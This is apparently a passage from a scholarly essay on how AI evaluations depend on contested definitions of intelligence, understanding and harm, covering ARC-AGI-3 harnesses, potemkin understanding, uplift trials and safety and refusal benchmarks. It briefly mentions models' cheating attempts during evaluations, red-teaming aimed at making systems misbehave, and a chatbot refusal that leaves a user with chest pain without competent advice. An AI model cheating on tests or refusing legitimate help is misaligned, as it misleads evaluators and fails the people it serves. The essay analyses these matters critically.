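This score is openly based on a theory of intelligence. The foundation calls it an "opinionated decision" to reduce every kind of efficiency, including time, computing power and risk, to the number of actions, so thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got its best score on a set of 55 games at a cost of \$18,817, or about \$340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly \$13 per game attempted, plus \$5 per game completed. Astra was therefore more efficient than the typical person in actions but far less efficient in cost.

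"Human-level" also needs a definition. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model has to write notes to carry information from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model thinks, but this explains little of the gap, since at the highest setting Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and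 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said that its models are trained to keep their earlier reasoning, but the official setup discarded it after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but the complaint is reasonable, because human players don't forget their plans after each move.

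Harding and Sharadin would mostly agree with OpenAI here. They treat the supporting software as part of the background conditions, and ask whether the model reliably succeeds under any conditions when it tries. They also think a fair comparison may have to give each model the conditions that suit it best, just as poor lighting would make a bad test of Kevin. But they add that very complex software may amount to a new model, and that where to draw this line is partly a matter of convention.

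ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for a different reason. It wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to manage its own notes. This fits Chollet's definition as well, because deciding what to remember is arguably part of learning efficiently. Both sides can therefore appeal to the same idea of intelligence while disagreeing about what counts as part of the learner and what counts as its equipment.

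That disagreement does little damage if people report the harness, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now does for each result. Without that information, comparisons can be badly wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

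### What remains after a clear report

Suppose an evaluator published everything, including the prompts, harnesses, refusals, cheating attempts and individual answers. Two well-informed readers could then agree that Astra almost matches or beats people at these games when it keeps its reasoning, and does much worse when it has only its notes. They could recalculate the scores with equal weights or with item response theory. If they still preferred different scores, it would probably be because they had different uses for them. I would call these choices technical, even though some change a score enormously.

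Social reasoning is a harder case. More tests could show whether a model recommends films badly because it does not know the films. But readers might disagree about whether knowing what people enjoy is part of social reasoning or only knowledge that social reasoning draws on. They could then accept all the new results and still disagree about the model's score for social reasoning.

The definition of intelligence is contested in the same way. Chollet's definition favours a system that knows very little but learns quickly over one that learned almost every existing job during training but picks up new ones slowly. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of work would choose the other system, and more information about either one would not change her mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds the same split over the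 claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on performance supported the claim, while definitions based on acquiring skills did not. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and Astra's results have since made part of that evidence out of date.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended. So even people who accept Chollet's definition can disagree about how much the results on 55 games show. For most purposes they could report the action counts and leave out the word "AGI". But if a law or contract takes effect when AGI arrives, someone has to decide which definition applies.

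## Whether tests of understanding depend on an account of understanding

A school that is thinking of buying an AI physics tutor wants to know whether the tutor understands physics. It can find out how many exam questions the system gets right, but people disagree about what that number says about understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and returns the entry for the time the user types in. EQUATION calculates the distance from

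$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $t$ is the time and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on a test where LOOK-UP gets 83%.

Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he considers a good score at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks a score is only evidence of understanding, and she prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about how objects fall. They agree on all the facts about the two programs. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which of them is right without an account of understanding.

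### What each account puts in the test

On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to do things such as make predictions, solve problems or say what would happen if conditions were different. A test of understanding therefore has to sample those abilities. Someone can accept such an account without accepting Dr Benchmark's verdict. If the test includes a time missing from LOOK-UP's table, EQUATION gives a good answer and LOOK-UP gives none, so someone who cares about how well abilities generalize would also prefer EQUATION.

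On model-based accounts, understanding consists of something inside the system, usually a representation of how the parts of the subject depend on one another. Exam scores are then only indirect evidence of understanding, and researchers also need to examine the system's internal workings. Chen and colleagues mention that researchers could recover the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a language model trained on sequences of legal moves. Another system predicted taxi routes well, but its predictions implied a map with impossible streets.

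In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out that intention from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because people mostly talk about things outside language.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of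 sticks, and the octopus cannot help. A test based on this account should include tasks that link words to things, such as picking out a coconut from a row of objects.

Philosophers of science are mostly interested in explanation. Carl Hempel thought that understanding was subjective, a psychological by-product of science, according to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). Henk de Regt disagrees. He thinks scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what it implies without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist knows that a ball thrown upwards will go higher on the Moon than on Earth before she works out how high.

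Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turn this into a plan for a test. De Regt is one of the co-authors. They treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and would measure it with three types of question:

- What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation, such as why charge is conserved.
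- W-questions ask how things would have been different under other conditions.

They argue that understanding, unlike knowledge, doesn't require everything a person relies on to be true, since scientists learn a lot from idealized theories. EQUATION's neglect of air resistance therefore doesn't count against it. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt and his colleagues have begun to work on whether such a benchmark is possible.

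Some people think understanding also requires experience. They doubt, for example, that someone who has never felt grief can fully understand a grieving person. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so this requirement would not change any test that evaluators could build now.

### A system that passes every exam

A hypothetical system called Crammer correctly answers every question in twenty years of school physics exams, including those that require explanations. When asked how far a dropped stone falls in 3 seconds on Earth, it correctly answers 44.1 metres. An examiner then moves the problem to the Moon, where gravitational acceleration is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. The stone should fall about 7.2 metres, but Crammer still answers 44.1. It makes similar mistakes whenever the examiner changes something that exams normally keep the same.

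| What understanding requires | Does Crammer understand falling objects? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to exam questions | Yes |
| Correct answers to altered problems too | No |
| Information, explanations and w-questions, as a matter of degree | To a limited degree |
| An internal model of how distance depends on time and gravity | Probably not, but the answers alone cannot prove it |
| A connection between its words and the world | It depends on how Crammer learned them |

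The exam scores and the Moon mistake are the same in every row. An ability-based account can lead to either of the first two answers, depending on which abilities it includes, so defining understanding as an ability is not enough to specify a test. Barman and colleagues would give Crammer some credit, because they think a system that can explain a phenomenon but cannot reason about altered conditions may have a less sophisticated form of understanding.

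The examiner can also learn more by being precise about what Crammer is supposed to understand. Suppose researchers discover that it always multiplies the square of the time by 4.9. It would then have a good model of how distance depends on time on Earth, but no model of the role of gravity, so Dr Decode could credit it with understanding the relationship between distance and time but not gravity's role.

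Bender and Koller would give Crammer's training more weight than its answer to the Moon problem. If Crammer learned only from text, then in their view it does not understand the words "stone" and "fall", and answering 7.2 would not have changed that. If it also learned from watching stones fall, it might understand these words despite being bad at physics.

### Why exams work for people

Barman and colleagues argue that we should judge machines as we judge people, by what they can do. Schools do this with exams, but we trust an exam partly because of what we know about the people who take it. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, we assume she can also apply the law to cases the exam did not cover. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 could score in the top 10% on that exam, but that the same assumption might not hold for it.

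Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this assumption formally. Take the concept of a haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all relevant strings of text, such as possible definitions and possible haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

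$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Anyone who judges all the strings in a keystone set $S$ correctly must have understood the concept. Short keystone sets can exist because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haikus thinks the pattern is either 5-8-5 or 7-5-7. An examiner then needs to ask only whether a particular 5-7-5 poem is a haiku, because anyone with either wrong idea will say no.

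A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does. For instance, it might count as haiku both poems with a 5-7-5 pattern and any three-line poem about frogs. It could then answer an examiner's question about haiku correctly without understanding what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

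They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. It would also be enough for models to have no interpretations that people lack. If neither condition holds, an exam score can still predict how the model will do on similar questions, but it may not predict whether the model can write a haiku.

### Defining a concept and using it

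To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked each model to define each concept, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- Classification: deciding whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
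- Generation: producing an example that meets extra conditions, such as including a particular word.
- Editing: changing an example so that it fits the concept or no longer fits it.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. A model that guesses on the classification task will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled that task's error rate, but not the other two, to make 1 mean "no better than guessing".

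| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked whether the word rhymed, answered that it didn't.

One correct definition may not be enough to show that even a person understands a concept, so the researchers also simulated longer keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

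A model could make such mistakes because it has a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or because its answers don't fit any single idea. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether each of its own answers was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

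These contradictions are also a problem for the formal framework, which represents a model's idea of a concept as a single function. If GPT-4o writes a "slant rhyme" and then denies that it is one, no single function describes both responses.

Another test did not need human graders. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. The researchers also had it grade answers into which it had deliberately put a mistake. About 31% of the time, the model rejected its own answer or accepted one with a deliberate mistake. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded this answer as wrong. The researchers regard 31% as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses wrong answers that the model grades as right.

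### No human comparison

The main weakness of the study is that it did not give the tasks to people. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply. If many people who can define a slant rhyme fail to recognize one, a correct definition is not enough to show understanding in people either, and a model that fails in the same way is making a mistake that people also make. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar concern with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they chose these examples to illustrate the point.

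The post's author doubts that people would do as badly as the models, and considers the results some evidence that models generalize poorly. But the post understates the error rates for generation and editing by halving figures that had not been doubled. GPT-4o's rate for generating game theory examples was 0.78, which corresponds to 7 failures in 9 attempts, while half that rate would require an impossible 3.5 failures.

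Some of the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. In one, the model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse), sometimes without repeating any number. An economist who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake. On average, the seven models failed about 71% of the generation tasks in game theory but only about 16% of those on psychological biases, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none.

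Some of the correct answers were also open to dispute. To test knowledge of biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. A model marked wrong may therefore have agreed with one of the psychologists. On average, the models misclassified about 35% of these posts. But they also misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, where the definitions are exact, so disputed labels cannot explain all the errors.

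The framework also presupposes an account of understanding. It equates understanding with judging every string correctly, however a system does this, so an impossibly large table of correct judgements would count as perfect understanding. Dr Decode could therefore take a model's failures as evidence against understanding but would not accept a perfect record as proof of it. Under the framework, a system that misjudges a single poem has not understood haikus, a strictness that Barman and colleagues avoid.

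No one appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026, but there are related results. *CORE* (2025), a paper on training models in mathematics, reported that models that had failed an exercise could usually recite the definition of the concept it tested. GPT-4o, for example, could state the rational root theorem correctly. But the researchers looked only at concepts on which a model had already failed, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often a model that knows a definition cannot use it.

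A test from July 2026 is closer to the examiner's Moon problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports three models' results on problems set in worlds with altered physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3 of 5 trials, GPT-5.5 passed 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 1. Claude passed the first stage every time, while Gemini failed it in four trials. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that leading models in mid-2026 could handle altered physics sometimes but not reliably.

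### Disputes that better scores could end

Better scores can settle a dispute about understanding if the two sides expect different scores. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In December 2019 they prompted the language model GPT-2 with a message saying that a bear was chasing them and they had only some sticks, and it generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

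Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this does not refute the prediction, because many of them have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers. A fair test would need a model trained only on text. Bender and Koller imagine one that learns from all the correct Java code on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. They take the meaning of a program to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, so researchers could test the model by asking it what unfamiliar programs would output. Both sides would have to agree on the test in advance, because otherwise a sceptic could respond to any pass by saying that the test was not sensitive enough.

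The potemkin objection also depends on how models perform. If future models could use every concept they can define, these tasks would give Mancoridis and colleagues no evidence of misunderstanding. People who deny that Crammer understands physics because it cannot handle altered problems would likewise have to reconsider if a later version solved every one they could think of.

Other disputes would remain whatever a system scored. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. The replies seem to come from someone who understands Chinese, but Searle says the person does not understand it. Someone who accepts his argument already grants that the replies are perfect, so more good replies will not change their mind.

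Chen and colleagues describe an even harder case. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex through many conversations. It has never met a second woman called Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. We may want to say that the therapist understands the first Alex but not the second. If so, its understanding depends on its history, and a tester could find the difference only in a record of its conversations, not in its behaviour or internal workings.

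Philosophers can similarly disagree about whether a model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries, even if they agree about every answer the model would ever give. Some think it does because people who had eaten strawberries wrote some of the model's training text. Others think the model itself needs contact with the world through something like senses.

In such cases people can still choose an account that suits their purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest that abilities matter most when an AI system is a tool, internal models when researchers study the system itself, and history or experience when the system is a companion or therapist. The school can therefore choose its physics tutor without deciding whether Searle is right, but it should test the tutor on altered problems because pupils will ask questions no examiner has thought of.

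### Evidence from inside models

Dr Decode would also want to look inside the tutor. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that researchers have already found internal structures that support some comparisons with human understanding. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it also connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, and principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

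Their main example for the conceptual level is a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern appeared when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge, so it did not stand for bridges in general. To test whether the pattern affected the model's answers, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what Claude writes, and model-based accounts of understanding usually require such an effect.

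Their evidence for principled understanding includes "grokking". During training, a model may seem for a long time to only memorize its examples, then suddenly become good at new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as the compression of information, according to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On his account, the fall in complexity is relevant to whether the model understands, apart from any improvement in its scores.

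Someone with an ability-based view would take the formula inside EQUATION as a good reason to expect correct answers for times that nobody has tested. If those answers were wrong, the formula would not persuade her that EQUATION understands. Bender and Koller would still want to know whether the bridge pattern came from text alone or also from pictures. For people who think that understanding requires experience, none of these findings settles the matter, because nobody knows how to recognize an experience in a model's activity.

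Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model can contain shallow shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. A tutor might have both the formula for falling objects and a stock of remembered exam answers, and use the formula for only some questions. If it correctly answered a question about the Moon, researchers could disable the formula and ask again. If the answer stayed the same, the tutor probably had not needed the formula.

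## Whether tests of safety depend on an account of harm

A burglar asks a chatbot how to open a common type of lock, follows its instructions and robs a house. If the chatbot had refused, he would have found a video within minutes and robbed the same house. One person may call the reply harmful because it explains how to commit a crime, while another may say it did no harm because the householder would have been robbed anyway. They agree about what the chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards, but they have different accounts of harm. Common safety metrics differ in much the same way.

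### Harm as a comparison

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls the counterfactual comparative account the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is the difference in her welfare. For example, if a patient follows a chatbot's advice and her welfare falls to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, when it would otherwise have been 7, the advice did 3 points of harm.

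*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses two serious problems that the philosopher Ben Bradley raised for this account. One is pre-emption, in which a cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack made him no worse off, yet it seems obvious that it harmed him. The chatbot's reply to the burglar raises the same problem, because the video would have had the same effect a few minutes later.

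The other problem is how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

On a non-comparative account, an act harms someone if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or injury, whatever would have happened otherwise. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has harmed her even if the next car would have broken it too. But this account does not easily cover losses that leave people well off. A thief who takes \$1,000 from a billionaire does not put her in a bad state, though most people would say he harmed her. Death is also difficult, because it is unclear whether a dead person is in any state at all.

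### Two formal versions

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving a placebo. If $U$ is how well off the person actually is and $U_0$ is how well off she would have been under the default, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_0 - U)\right]$$

Because of the maximum, gains to some people do not cancel out losses to others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If each treatment works equally often on patients who would have died and on those who would have recovered anyway, the results are:

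| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients the treatment saves | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived. But in a placebo-controlled trial, either treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, so doctors could not distinguish the two from trial results alone. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so calculating the harm requires a model of how the treatment works. Similarly, two chatbots for people who want to stop drinking could have the same success rate even if one made some users relapse who would otherwise have stopped.

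Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than both the default and an outcome she could have had under some alternative. To decide what caused the outcome, they hold some of the actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. If we hold fixed that the burglar never used the video, the chatbot's reply caused the burglary.

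The default also explains the case of the golf clubs, since Robin had no particular reason to expect them. Beckers and colleagues think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on which kind of default is used. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, because the doctor did what the default required. Beckers and colleagues can say that the doctor harmed the patient, because the reaction left her below the default level of welfare.

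Reasonable people can disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of their definition. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about chest pain and the user goes to hospital too late, whether the refusal harmed him depends on whether he was entitled to expect competent advice. Someone who thinks he was entitled to it can agree with the chatbot's makers about what happened and still conclude that the refusal harmed him.

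### Harming, wronging and offending

People can object to what an AI system or its maker does without claiming that it made anyone worse off. If an employee of an AI company secretly reads a user's private conversations and never acts on them, he wrongs her, though her life may go exactly as it would have otherwise. A runner who wins a race, by contrast, makes her rivals worse off without wronging them. Offending someone means causing an unpleasant reaction such as disgust or embarrassment, which may pass in a minute and leave the person no worse off in other ways.

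One reply can do all three, as when racist abuse drives a student to drop a course. But anyone who combines them in one test needs a reason, since the ranking can depend on the weights, as it did for the two chatbots compared earlier. A breach of privacy or copyright raises another kind of complaint, because the person complaining may care more about her rights than her welfare.

### What common safety metrics assume

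Three common kinds of metric treat the burglar's question differently:

| Metric | What it compares the reply with | Result for the lock instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of text | A description of harmful content | Harmful |
| Refusal of listed requests | A refusal | Failure, if the request is on the list |
| Uplift | The user's chance of success without the system | Almost no effect |

A person or model rating text usually has only the request and the reply. These are enough to identify an insult or a set of instructions, but not to tell whether the user already knew the answer. The ratings therefore resemble a non-comparative account of harm, except that they apply to the text rather than to a person's state. They might still predict harm if harmful text usually changes what users do, but someone would have to check that.

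Tests of refusal start from a list of requests that a model should decline. They never count a refusal as harmful, just as the formula of Richens and colleagues never counts the default action as harmful. The model passes by following a rule, whether or not its help would have made anyone worse off. This fits the view that assisting a burglar is wrong even when the help makes no difference.

Uplift is how much a system raises a user's chance of success at a task. If the chance is $p_1$ with the system and $p_0$ without it, the uplift is $p_1 - p_0$, or $p_1/p_0$ as a ratio. As a comparative measure, uplift inherits the problem of pre-emption. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, and a 20% chance with either of two chatbots or with both. Each chatbot adds 15 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but nothing if the other is already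 available. Each company could truthfully say that its release made no difference, although withdrawing both chatbots would cut the chance to 5%.

Uplift can also occur without harming anyone. A student and a poisoner might get the same help with a chemistry problem, but only the poisoner intends to hurt people. To estimate harm from uplift, a researcher needs to know how many people would try to misuse the help and how badly others would suffer if they succeeded.

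### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. Language models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, which raised the concern that they could help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

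The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

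Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the language models did better in the cell task, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without them, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks suggested that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

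Hong and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the models' replies for harmfulness, but participants received step-by-step instructions for growing cells. A rater looking for specific, usable laboratory advice would probably have flagged many such replies, even if the reader could not carry them out or could have learned the same thing elsewhere. In both groups, participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices may have found hard to recognize. A content-based measure could therefore have indicated considerable danger even though the comparative measure showed no clear increase in completed work.

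The comparative measure depends on choices too. Uplift can be measured by completion of the core tasks, which gives 5.2% against 6.6%, or by how far novices get, using the 21 steps. An average can also hide opposite effects. Some participants may have succeeded only because of a model while others failed because a model misled them, and the trial could not show how many were in either group.

Participants in the trial mostly used models that were available in June 2025, with a few newer ones in the last weeks, so the trial does not describe the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because later tools make fewer errors and users may get better at asking for help. The difference between what a reply contains and what it enables a reader to do would remain with any model, but a better one could make it much smaller.

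### How safety benchmarks define safety

Most safety benchmarks do not measure outcomes for people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of results that fell on one side of a binary choice, such as harmful or harmless. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Fewer still, 36 in all, distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and say that the counts show trends more than precise amounts.

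These findings fit an earlier review of about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks. That review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), found that a rapidly growing number of researchers objected to how benchmarks define what is safe or unsafe.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, the model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up about 5 in 10,000 queries, and 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 79 in 10,000. The formula gives

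$$(1-0.978)\times 0.0005 \approx 0.00001 \qquad (1-0.806)\times 0.0079 \approx 0.0015$$

The second result is about 140 times the first. The paper gives about 0.0115 for violence and extremism, which does not follow from its formula. This is still a measure of exposure, since it does not track what anyone did with the replies.

Yu and colleagues made a trial benchmark about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the researchers' standard. But they estimated that the total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot for one child needs the rate per conversation, while a health service planning for the whole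 country may need the total.

Yu and colleagues' estimate compares each reply with a competent response from someone helping the teenager. That response plays the same role as the default level of welfare in Beckers and colleagues' account. If the replies were instead compared with the teenager having nobody to talk to, some of the inadequate ones could count as benefits. Yu and colleagues present their figures as illustrations and say the figures do not measure how many people came to harm.

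### Whether refusing harmful requests is one attribute

A benchmark maker might hope to measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without asking what happens to people. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such tendency could explain the scores in HELM Safety, a suite of tests for comparing language models. They used the realist requirement that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. They named the attribute "harmful refusal" and defined it as a tendency to refuse prompts that are dangerous or violate a policy.

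Four of the suite's datasets looked relevant, but on three of them almost every model passed almost every item, with averages between 92% and 94%, so these were of little use for distinguishing between models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. The items either ask directly for something harmful, put such a request in a longer scenario, or ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

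They first checked whether a single number for each model could account for its passes and failures. Using item response theory, they hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different statistical models predicted the hidden results. The best version with one ability per model gave the true result an average probability of about 72% (a geometric average, which penalizes confident mistakes). A version with a separate ability for each of the three types of item reached about 77% and did better in all five repetitions. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on requests in longer scenarios but only at 0.451 with ability on copyright.

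Stewart and colleagues think the copyright items differ from the rest because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. A model that has not memorized a song may pass without refusing anything. The complaint is also different, because copying a song may violate the songwriter's rights but does not put anyone in physical danger. When the researchers left out the copyright items, two abilities still predicted the results slightly better than one. They do not claim that this proves there are two distinct attributes.

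The researchers then checked whether models from different companies passed the same items when their overall ability was equal. They might not if, for example, one model passes 90 of 100 copyright items and 60 of 100 direct requests, and another does the reverse. Both pass 150 of 200 items, but the first is more likely to pass a typical copyright item. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the single score, the models differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types, only 1 item still differed. A second statistical method gave a similar drop, from 17 items to 2.

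The drop does not prove that the companies' models are otherwise alike, because the scores used for matching came from the same items, so matching may have removed real differences. The sample was also small (21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic), and two language models judged all the replies. The better-supported finding is that a single score hides how models differ across types of request. Stewart and colleagues did not rule out a tendency to refuse, which HarmBench scores could reflect together with memorization and other influences.

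### Why red-teaming success rates may not be comparable

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and the reported result is often the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about safety.

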